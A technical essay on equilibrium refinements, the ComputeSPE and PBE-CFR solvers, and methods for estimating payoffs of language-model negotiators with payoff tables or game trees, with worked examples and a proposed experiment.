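A strategy profile σ is a subgame perfect equilibrium if its restriction to each subgame is a Nash equilibrium of that subgame. A subgame is a part of the game that the players could treat as a separate game. It starts at a position that is alone in its information set, contains everything that follows, and never includes only part of an information set.

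In the bargaining example, Player 2's decision after an offer of 2 is a subgame, and its only equilibrium is to accept. Player 1 then compares 2 with 8 and makes the low offer. The threat equilibrium has zero regret in the whole game but a regret of 1 in this subgame.

When moves are hidden, subgame perfection may not rule out any Nash equilibria. In GAME1, Player 2 never sees Player 1's action, so any smaller part of the tree that includes Player 2's decision would split an information set. The whole game is therefore the only subgame, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Wolitzky notes that this makes subgame perfection too permissive in most games with hidden information.

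### Beliefs at an information set

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium covers these cases by adding beliefs. Suppose Player 1 now demands 7 and threatens to walk away. Its outside offer is high or low with equal probability, and Player 2 can't see which. Player 2 earns 3 if it accepts. If it refuses, Player 1 walks away if its outside offer is high, leaving Player 2 with 1, and backs down if the offer is low, leaving Player 2 with 6.

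If Player 1 always makes the demand with a high outside offer and makes it a third of the time with a low one, Player 2 should believe that the outside offer is high with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

Refusing then earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.25, so Player 2 should accept. If Player 1 always makes the demand, refusing earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5, so Player 2 should refuse.

Now suppose refusing would earn Player 2 at most 2 in either case, so no belief could justify refusing. A Nash equilibrium could still have Player 1 avoid the demand for fear of a refusal. Subgame perfection wouldn't exclude that equilibrium, because Player 2's two positions share an information set, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium would.

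The formal solution is a pair (σ, μ), where μ(h | I) is the probability that the player at information set I assigns to position h. The player's believed payoff is

sum over positions h in I of μ(h | I) × (expected payoff from h onwards under σ)

Konicki and colleagues use a definition that Giacomo Bonanno published in 2011, with three conditions:

- At every information set, the player cannot raise its believed payoff by changing its own strategy.
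- Where play reaches I with positive probability, μ(h | I) equals the probability of reaching h divided by the probability of reaching I.
- One ranking of positions by plausibility fits all the strategies and beliefs. An action that a player uses leaves plausibility unchanged, an unused action lowers it, and beliefs give positive probability only to the most plausible positions in an information set, and to all of those.

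The third condition also restricts beliefs at positions that play never reaches. Suppose Player 1 avoids a position where Player 2 would choose d over e. A third player who moves afterwards without seeing Player 2's choice must then believe that Player 2 chose d.

Definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium vary. Wolitzky warns that the weakest one, which requires Bayes' rule only at points reached in equilibrium, doesn't even guarantee subgame perfection.

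### ComputeSPE: solving from the leaves upward

In their 2025 study, Konicki and colleagues introduced ComputeSPE, an algorithm that finds a subgame perfect equilibrium in four steps:

1. Find every position where a subgame starts.
2. Solve the subgames that contain no smaller ones, using an ordinary Nash solver.
3. Fix those strategies, move up to the next larger subgames, and solve only the information sets that remain.
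4. Repeat until the whole game has a solution.

In the first bargaining example, ComputeSPE fixes Player 2's acceptance and then solves Player 1's choice. It solves each information set at most once, so its running time, excluding the Nash solver's, is proportional to the size of the tree. An earlier method that lists combinations of strategies can take exponential time. If the tree has no smaller subgames, ComputeSPE returns an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

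To test ComputeSPE, Konicki and colleagues measured the largest regret in any subgame of the estimated trees. The plain Nash solver didn't happen to find subgame perfect solutions, and its worst subgame regret grew as the tree got larger. ComputeSPE's regrets were so much smaller that the researchers plotted them on a scale about a thousand times finer in one game and ten times finer in the other.

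### PBE-CFR: regret under consistent beliefs

PBE-CFR, from the 2026 study, adapts counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) describes how ordinary CFR applies a learning rule called regret matching separately at each information set. The rule adds up how much better each action would have done than the strategy in use, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. For example, if two actions have totals of 3 and 1, it chooses them with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4.

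CFR weights each regret by the probability that the other players' strategies and chance lead to the information set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this keeps a player learning at information sets that play rarely reaches. But the weight is zero if the opponent's strategy never leads there. In the first bargaining example, suppose Player 2 plans to walk away and Player 1 offers 2 only 1% of the time. The regret for not accepting is 1, but CFR counts it as 0.01. If Player 1 stops making the offer, CFR adds no further regret to correct Player 2's threat.

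PBE-CFR counts the full regret of 1, as if play had reached the decision. Where an information set holds several positions, it weights them by the player's beliefs. The quantity it minimizes for action a at information set I is

(1/T) × sum over T iterations of (believed payoff from a − believed payoff from the current strategy)

After each iteration, the algorithm updates the beliefs. It uses Bayes' rule in the parts of the tree that play reaches, and elsewhere it divides the probability equally among the most plausible positions. At the end, it averages the strategies and computes beliefs that match the averaged strategies.

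The convergence proof covers only two-player zero-sum games. It limits the regret at an information set to

(payoff range) × (number of actions) / √T

With a range of 10 and four actions, the upper limit after 5,000 iterations is 0.57. The proof also assumes, without a separate argument, that averaging the strategies can't raise regret above the average during the run, which isn't always true. Suppose Player 1 wins 1 when two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If both players show heads in the same half of the iterations and tails in the other half, Player 1 always wins and has an average regret of −1. Averaging the strategies raises Player 1's regret to 0.

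Measurements are therefore more informative, especially for games that aren't zero-sum. Konicki and colleagues tested PBE-CFR on about 2,000 trees estimated from variants of GenGoof in which neither player sees the chance event before moving. They averaged each tree's largest local regret, the most a player could gain by changing its action at one information set:

| Iterations | Four actions, about 1,200 trees | Five actions, about 800 trees |
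|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These regrets of 0.0073 to 0.0113 are small relative to payoffs on the order of 10. But ten times as many iterations reduced them by only 30% and 15%, compared with 68% at the 1/√T rate, so more iterations may not bring them to zero. PBE-CFR usually took longer than CFR, but the running times were of the same order of magnitude.

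### Which equilibrium makes a better training target

Konicki and colleagues also tested whether refined equilibria help PSRO find better strategies. They compared training targets by the regret of the model's solution in the full game. For BARGAIN, their negotiation game, they added up regret from the fifth round onwards and used a permutation test to check whether subgame perfect targets gave lower totals than plain Nash targets. M is the number of information sets per player that can receive a new policy in each round. These are the p-values:

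| M | Model solved with plain Nash | Model solved with subgame perfection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.862 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.823 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 0.636 | 0.086 |

Subgame perfect targets did better at M = 4 and M = 8, the settings that worked best overall. The results at M = 1, 2 and 16 were inconsistent, and plain Nash had the lower total in four of those six comparisons. None of the ten tests reaches the p-value of 0.005 that a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require. Still, if the targets were equally good and the tests independent, two or more p-values of 0.007 or less would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

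Running time also fell much lower at the best settings. With models solved by plain Nash, the longest trial fell from 11 hours to 3 at M = 4 and from 19 hours to 6 at M = 8. In GenGoof, subgame perfect targets also did better when the tree included only the first or the first two chance events.

The advantage appeared even when the researchers solved the final model for a Nash equilibrium rather than a subgame-perfect one, so it doesn't depend on judging models by subgame perfection. They suggest, but haven't tested, that equilibria with non-credible threats may be especially easy to exploit in the full game and therefore make poor training targets. In the bargaining example, Player 2 may also learn little about how to answer a low offer, because its training rarely includes one if Player 1 always meets the demand.

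Perfect Bayesian targets had mixed results in the 2026 study. In 25 trials of BARGAIN, neither perfect Bayesian nor plain Nash targets were clearly better. Plain Nash was slightly ahead at M = 4, and perfect Bayesian at M = 8. In GenGoof, perfect Bayesian targets mostly did better when both methods used trees with the same chance events, but this comparison had only five trials per setting and no significance test.

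Konicki and colleagues think the difference depends on how many information sets hold more than one position. In GenGoof, Player 2 never sees Player 1's action in the current round, so adding policies creates more information sets where Player 2 needs beliefs. In BARGAIN's trees, the only hidden information is whether each outside offer is high or low. Once both players reveal this, most information sets hold one position, so beliefs have no role in them.

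This explains why beliefs might add little to subgame perfection in BARGAIN, but not why perfect Bayesian targets did no better there than plain Nash targets. Where every information set holds one position, both refinements rule out the same threats, yet subgame perfect targets had done better than Nash in 2025. The studies used different solvers and did not compare the two refinements directly. Konicki and colleagues could have tested their explanation on the GenGoof variant with hidden chance events, but they used it only to evaluate the solver.

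The tree's simplifications also affect these results. In the full BARGAIN game, a player who reveals that its outside offer is high still keeps the exact value private. Some subgames in the tree exist only because the tree omits such details, so a solution that is subgame perfect in the tree may not be subgame perfect in the full game.

### Accuracy where play never goes

A game tree makes it possible to rule out non-credible threats, a benefit separate from reducing payoff error. In the first bargaining example, the threat equilibrium has zero regret even when every payoff is exact, so better estimates wouldn't remove it.

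This benefit still requires accurate payoffs, even at rarely reached leaves, where errors barely affect a profile's overall payoff. To judge Player 2's threat to walk away, the analyst must know whether walking away earns less than accepting, at a decision the equilibrium never reaches. If payoffs at each leaf have a standard deviation of 3 and the true difference is 1, each leaf needs 72 runs for the difference to equal two standard errors. The BARGAIN tests had a total of 100 runs per round across all new profiles. If the estimates wrongly rank walking away above accepting, ComputeSPE will treat the threat as credible and predict that Player 1 earns 2 instead of 8.

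## Payoff estimates for language-model negotiators

Konicki and colleagues trained the negotiators in BARGAIN for that one game. A firm that lets a general-purpose language model bargain for it may do no training at all, and the firm wants to know how the model will fare against other models. So far, researchers have mostly estimated this with payoff tables and averages.

### Fifteen negotiators in one table

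Smithline and colleagues presented an EGTA study of this question at a workshop in 2025. In the game, two agents divide seven items of one type, four of a second and one of a third. As in BARGAIN, each has private values for the items and an outside offer. Nine of the 15 agents were language models, each paired with a particular prompt. The other six were baselines that followed simple rules or were trained by reinforcement learning. A strategy in the table is a whole agent, from its first message to its last.

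The agents in each pairing negotiated over about 200 settings of the private values. If the two seats are interchangeable, 15 agents make 120 pairings, including each agent with itself, for a total of about 24,000 negotiations. An average of 200 runs has a standard error of about 7% of the payoffs' standard deviation. The researchers repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap games to see how much this uncertainty affected the results.

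They then compared the agents by regret. An agent's regret is roughly what a player loses by using that agent instead of the equilibrium strategy against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. OpenAI's o3-mini had a regret of 0.06 among the language models alone and 0.84 with the baselines included. A rigid baseline called "tough" had a regret of 49.5, which made it a very poor choice against equilibrium play, but it was useful as a test because it exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

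The change from 0.06 to 0.84 came from the other agents in the table, since o3-mini was the same. Neither figure covers agents outside the table.

o3-mini and GPT-4o also offered the best trade-off between total welfare and fairness, which the study measured by whether either side would prefer the other's share. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model now.

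### What an average leaves out

Smithline and colleagues read individual turns and found that some Claude agents had accepted offers worth less than their outside offer. A payoff table shows this mistake only as a lower average, if at all. Suppose every outside offer is worth 5. One agent closes half its negotiations at 7 and takes the outside offer in the rest, so it averages 6. Another gets 9 half the time and accepts 3 the other half, so it also averages 6. The second agent would average 7 if it took the outside offer instead of accepting 3.

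A game tree that includes the decision to accept would show a regret of 2 at that decision. Its solver could also combine the second agent's tough offers with the first agent's willingness to walk away, a strategy that has no row in the table. Smithline and colleagues report that adding more strategic guidance to the prompts, an easier fix for the same problem, reduced blatant mistakes.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) gives an example in which the record of who blocked a deal is misleading. Qwen3-Next-80B played all three representatives. The first made the only offer, the second could request a plan beforehand, and all three then voted. If any of them voted no, each received a fallback payoff. In one game, the fallback payoffs were 41, 42 and 42. The second representative requested a plan that would have paid 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one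 that would have paid 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and everyone received the fallback.

The payoffs show that the talks failed, and the votes show that the second representative blocked the deal. Neither shows that this representative had already requested a plan that would have made all three better off. In all 60 games of the final experiment, the representative who stood to lose had made such a request.

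Similar averages can also come from different ways of bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three trade coloured chips. In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the highest possible gains from trade, and groups of language models achieved up to 62%. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that other copies usually accepted, while people proposed trades that looked fairer but were rejected more often. No group included both people and models, so these averages don't show what would happen if a person negotiated with a model.

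### Newer models and newer measures

Researchers still use payoff tables. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation, presents its results as a table for a game in which each player chooses a language model, and each cell lists both players' payoffs. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 price negotiations between five models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 25 pairings with about 600 runs each.

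A payoff table at least lists an agent's payoffs separately for each opponent. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models, reports that more capable agents increased the total gains but also took more from weaker counterparts. A ranking with one score per model would average the payoffs against weaker and stronger opponents.

Many studies now also measure individual turns. *PieArena* (2026), which uses business-school negotiation cases, reports behavioural measures alongside its rankings. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues measure when an agent makes concessions and how rigidly it holds its position.

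Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. They tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on the same 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated counterpart. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in at least 95% of the cases where one was possible, but their shares of the available surplus ranged from 0.52 to 0.69.

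| Model | Deals reached, when possible | Share of surplus when a deal was reached | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 have almost the same average, but GLM-5.1 got better prices and lost more deals. The model that closed the most deals did poorly on price.

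The study is also relevant to the mistake that Smithline and colleagues found. In a third of the negotiations, no price could benefit both sides. Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal in those cases, and the other made one 0.17% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 committed no serious violations of any kind. The test was easier in one respect, because each agent only had to remember a single price limit and not compare a bundle of items with an outside offer. In April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues still listed accepting losing deals among the systematic failures of frontier models.

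Offer-level data can also explain a surprising average. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) simulated price negotiations in which one side knew its opponent's price limit and the other knew only a range. All five models tested reached deals in at least 97% of trials, and with every model the less informed side got more of the surplus. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers using Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of the surplus, compared with 52% when both sides knew. The offers show that the less informed side did better because it opened with a price beyond its opponent's true limit in about two thirds of trials, while the informed side opened less aggressively and conceded more.

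### One branch per model

None of these studies shows that a game tree would have estimated the payoffs more accurately. Whether it would depends on what a branch of the tree represents. The calculations in this and the next three subsections are not from the studies.

The simplest tree begins with the draw of private values and then has each player choose a model for the whole negotiation. The players' choices then have known probabilities, and every branch identifies the policy being used. The earlier analysis showed that these conditions are enough to keep pooling unbiased. But there is almost no data to pool, because each pairing of models has its own leaves. Negotiations between o3-mini and GPT-4o, for example, end at different leaves from those between o3-mini and Claude.

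The pairings share the random draw of values and outside offers, but the analyst already knows its distribution, so counting the draws adds no information. With a payoff table, the analyst can use the same distribution to construct a control variate, or run every pairing on the same 200 settings.

This tree offers more strategies than a table of whole agents. If each player sees whether its own outside offer is high or low before it picks one of the 15 agents, it has 15 × 15 = 225 plans, such as "o3-mini if high, GPT-4o if low". The table includes only the 15 plans that use the same agent in both cases. The existing 24,000 negotiations can supply payoffs for all 225 plans if the 200 settings include enough of each case.

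Estimating the payoff from switching models partway through a negotiation would require new runs, because the existing transcripts don't show how one model continues a negotiation that another began.

### One branch per offer

If the game tree's branches are the offers themselves, the analyst can pool one model's replies across its opponents. When two opponents have made identical offers, o3-mini should choose its next move with the same probabilities against both, provided that its instructions, private values and the rest of the conversation are also the same.

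Unlike a strategy in GAME1, a language model's prompt doesn't specify how often the model will make each choice, such as offering three items or accepting two. The analyst has to estimate these probabilities by counting the model's choices, much as with chance events. As shown earlier, counts from a single pairing only reproduce the plain average, so any gain over that average has to come from opponents whose negotiations overlap.

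There is a lot of room for them not to overlap. An offer can include from 0 to 7 items of the first type, 0 to 4 of the second and 0 or 1 of the third:

8 × 5 × 2 = 80 possible offers

| Offers made so far | Possible sequences | Average runs per sequence, with 24,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 300 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 512,000 | 0.05 |

Real negotiators concentrate on a few sensible offers, so some sequences would have far more runs than the average. But the table doesn't count private values, which also affect what a model does. If each pairing negotiates once per setting, each model has only 15 negotiations there, one against each agent, including a copy of itself.

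Suppose that two opponents in the same setting open with the same offer 20% of the time. The model's first reply to a typical opening then has data from 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8 negotiations on average, which would cut the error from that step substantially. For its second reply, the negotiations must also agree on the first reply and on the opponent's next offer. With probabilities of 50% and 20% for those, the figure is

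1 + 14 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.28

Most of the benefit is gone by the second reply. The analyst could merge settings with similar private values to increase overlap, but this might introduce a lasting bias.

### Replaying one decision

A language model whose only memory is the transcript can continue a negotiation from any saved point. An analyst can therefore send it the same history 100 times and count the replies, without waiting for separate negotiations to reach that history. This takes 100 calls, as many as ten complete negotiations of ten turns each, and estimates the probability of any particular reply with a standard error of at most 0.05.

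Ali used this method on 36 saved histories of negotiations between copies of GPT-4.1 and collected four new final offers for each. Replays are most useful at decisions that ordinary runs rarely reach, such as the reply to a very low offer, where the analyst needs accurate payoffs in the tree to test whether a threat is credible. The new replies can improve the estimated probabilities at that decision, but they must not count as extra visits to it, because the analyst chose to replay it.

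Ali's main experiment also shows a case where pooling would be valid but useless. Two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that all three votes had to be yes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. Groups reached an agreement that benefited everyone in 31 of 60 games with this display and in 6 of 60 without it.

The voters never saw the display, so the same offer put them in the same situation in both versions, and an analyst could pool their votes. Pooling would not reduce noise, though, because there was none in these outcomes. All 37 offers that benefited everyone passed, and the representative who would have lost from the other 83 vetoed them all. The uncertainty was all in the proposer's choice, and those data can't be combined because the proposer's prompt differed between the two versions.

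### One branch per instruction

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) uses a third kind of branch. In its dialogue trees, a player chooses an instruction for the language model, such as to sound assertive or submissive, and the model then writes a message. The solver picks the instructions, so their probabilities are known, and the model's message is the only chance event.

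One study tested solver-guided language models on scheduling meetings, trading fruit and holding debates, with 200 generated games of each kind. A second language model assigned the payoffs. Players who switched from an unguided model to the solver's instructions gained 0.106 on average in debates, 0.037 in meetings and 0.038 in fruit trading. Once both players followed the instructions, a player could still gain 0.024 in debates, 0.010 in meetings and 0.009 in fruit trading by deviating.

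Instructions make pooling more promising if the tree leaves out the text of the messages. Suppose each player sends two messages, each in one of two tones, so it has four possible sequences of tones. It chooses a sequence after learning whether its outside offer is high or low, so it has 4 × 4 = 16 plans, and the two players have 256 combinations of plans. The tree has only 64 leaves, because there are four combinations of outside offers and each of the two players has four sequences (4 × 4 × 4).

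If all four combinations of outside offers are equally likely, 6,400 negotiations would provide 25 runs per cell of a full table, or 100 per leaf of the tree. Each payoff estimate in the tree uses four leaves, so it draws on 400 runs. This cuts the variance from noise within leaves to a sixteenth of that in the table, without matching individual offers. The tree can reuse runs this way because many plans use the same instructions in the same situation. A tree with one branch per model can get the same benefit only if the analyst simulates plans that use different models in different situations.

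Gemp and colleagues also used a payoff table with PSRO, which can add instructions that nobody thought of at the start. They had both kinds of model available, but they reported how well the instructions work, not which model estimates payoffs more accurately.

### Sorting messages into moves

An analyst who builds a game tree from offers has to know when an agent has made one. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price mentioned in free text may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Their agents therefore make, accept and reject offers through separate software commands, and use another command for conversation. This makes each formal move unambiguous, and the other side can still read the conversation.

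The words still affect later moves. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the counterpart set its prices by fixed rules, and another model only put its decisions into words. In some versions, the wording hinted truthfully at how the counterpart tended to bargain. All 13 models tested earned less with these hints than without them, by 0.009 to 0.063 of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues think warm wording led the models to concede too much and pressure made their bargaining brittle.

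This gives a rough idea of the error from a tree that records prices and ignores wording. If half the runs come from each version, the tree's estimate for a model with a gap of 0.063 would be off by about 0.03 for each version. The study's confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.25 per negotiation. With 200 runs, a table that separates the two versions would have a standard error of 0.018, so it would be more accurate than the merged tree however many runs the tree pooled. The hints had a smaller effect on all eleven models retested in negotiations based on real Amazon prices, so merging would probably cause less bias there.

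The analyst could add the tone of each message to the tree, but would have to classify it reliably. In Gemp and colleagues' debates, a separate model identified the intended style of argument in 75 of 100 messages. Suppose two styles lead to payoffs of 6 and 2, and a quarter of the runs labeled as each style actually used the other. The two averages then converge to 5 and 3. An analyst who told the negotiators which style to use can avoid this error by labeling each run with the instructed style instead of the apparent one.

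Promises and lies are harder to classify because the analyst usually has no instruction to go by. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a language model rate agents' honesty from 0 to 4. A second judge from another company ranked the experiments almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.979), but the two judges' absolute scores differed. If the tree split messages into "honest" and "misleading" branches at a score of 2, changing the judge would move some messages to the other branch.

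The order of events may also matter. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined three open-weight models and found that their internal estimates of an opponent gave extra weight to the first and latest observations and drifted further from correct probability updates over long interactions. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model will treat two negotiations alike just because they contain the same offers in a different order or have reached the same current offer.

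Language models can help outline a game tree. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) describes a system that turns a game's written rules into a tree, and with the best model it succeeded on every game in the test set. However, the system starts from rules and doesn't sort the messages in a transcript into moves.

### Failed calls and changed models

Every turn by a language model takes time and usually money, which limits the number of runs. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament that pits nine language models against other kinds of negotiating software. Each model negotiated for 40 simulated days in each role. With 40 independent results, the standard error of an average is 16% of the standard deviation, more than twice what it would be with 200 results.

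Each call in that tournament had a limit of 90 seconds, and after two retries the agent forfeited the day. A payoff average should include forfeits if the user will have the same time limit and hardware, because the user would experience them too. A game tree can represent a failed call as a separate chance event. If the hardware improves, the analyst could then change the probability of failure and keep the payoffs from completed negotiations. With a table that stores only averages, the analyst would need new runs.

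Payoffs can also change between versions of a model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 0.694 of the surplus and version 4.7 captured 0.660, while GPT-5.4 captured 0.531 and GPT-5.5 captured 0.606. If the label "GPT" covered equal numbers of runs from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average would be wrong by almost 0.04 for both. Both tables and trees therefore need a dated model version recorded for every run. Mixing versions affects more of the estimates in a tree, because one outdated reply can enter the estimates for many opponents.

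### Strategies written as code

Many of these difficulties disappear if the language model writes a strategy once, as a program, and doesn't take part in the play. Hennes and colleagues call their version code-space response oracles. In each round of PSRO, the model receives the rules and either the current opponents' source code or a description of them, and writes a program to beat them. In one version, it can revise a losing program up to ten times.

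A program makes matching much easier. The analyst can run it on any history to see what it does and, if it randomizes, can often read the probabilities from the code. The code also shows which parts of the history the program uses. If two negotiating programs used only the latest offer, the round number and their own private values, the analyst could merge all histories that agree on those without causing bias. The merge would no longer be valid if a new program used something else, such as the opening offer.

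Some of the programs use much of the history. The best one for repeated rock-paper-scissors combined 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next move and gave the recently successful ones much more weight. Few different histories would be equivalent for such a program, so a tree could merge very few of them.

Having the language model write programs that play the game also reduces the number of model calls. A model that chooses every move needs 1,000 calls for one match of 1,000 rounds. Writing the programs for twenty iterations of PSRO, with up to ten revisions each, takes at most 20 × 11 = 220 calls, plus any calls to describe the opponents. The analyst can then fill the payoff table without calling the model again, so running each pairing more often may be easier than building a game tree.

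The programs played reasonably well. Hennes and colleagues scored rock-paper-scissors strategies by their average result against 43 existing programs minus their worst loss to any of them. The best version of their method scored 122. A language model that chose every move scored 126, and the best earlier one scored 155. In repeated Leduc hold'em, their strongest version lost an average of 4.4 to an equilibrium strategy, while PSRO with neural networks lost 58.4.

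Neither game involves conversation. A program can calculate a counteroffer, but to write or understand a persuasive message, it would probably have to call a language model during play. The replies would again be random and costly, and the analyst would again have to sort them into moves. Hennes and colleagues also leave open whether the method can handle games in which players observe far more information.

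### A direct test of tree against table

There appears to be no published study that estimates language models' payoffs with both a tree and a table from the same negotiations. The item-division game would be a suitable place to try it, with formal offers made through software commands and the messages kept as text. A test could go as follows:

1. Choose eight agents and fix their model versions, prompts and settings. They make 36 pairings, counting each agent with its own copy, if a coin toss decides who opens.
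2. Run 30 of the pairings on the same 200 settings of the private values, which takes 6,000 negotiations. Leave the other six out.
3. Use these transcripts to build a plain table, a corrected table and a tree whose branches are offers.
4. Run all 36 pairings on 1,000 new settings each, and use these 36,000 negotiations only to check the estimates.
5. Compare the payoff errors, then solve each model and compare the regret of the equilibria.

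The corrected table is a fairer comparison for the tree than plain averages. It should adjust for the known distribution of private values and use regression to fill the six empty cells. AIVAT's corrections for players' moves aren't directly available here because they require the probabilities of those moves. The analyst could estimate these probabilities with replays, but would have to pay for the extra calls.

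All methods should use the same total compute. If sorting the messages for the tree takes a tenth as much compute as the negotiations, the table should get 220 settings per pairing instead of 200. The analyst should also repeat the comparison with only 20 or 50 settings, where a biased tree is most likely to estimate payoffs more accurately than an unbiased table.

With a standard deviation of 0.25 of the surplus, the standard error per pairing would be 0.008 for the check runs and 0.018 for a plain table. The test would take 42,000 negotiations, just under three times as many as Bergemann and colleagues ran.

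The check runs can measure regret only among the eight agents. To look for larger weaknesses, the analyst could test each equilibrium against strategies written to beat it and against a rigid negotiator like "tough". The equilibria of the auctions and markets in *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* can be calculated exactly, so a smaller trial could use one of those.

The overlap calculation above suggests that the tree will gain little on the 30 pairings that already have runs. It has more to gain on the six missing pairings, because it can combine one agent's recorded replies with another's, while the table's estimates for those pairings rely on general patterns. This works only if each agent has already faced the offers the other would make, so the analyst should also report how often the check runs for those pairings reach a sequence of offers that the tree doesn't contain.
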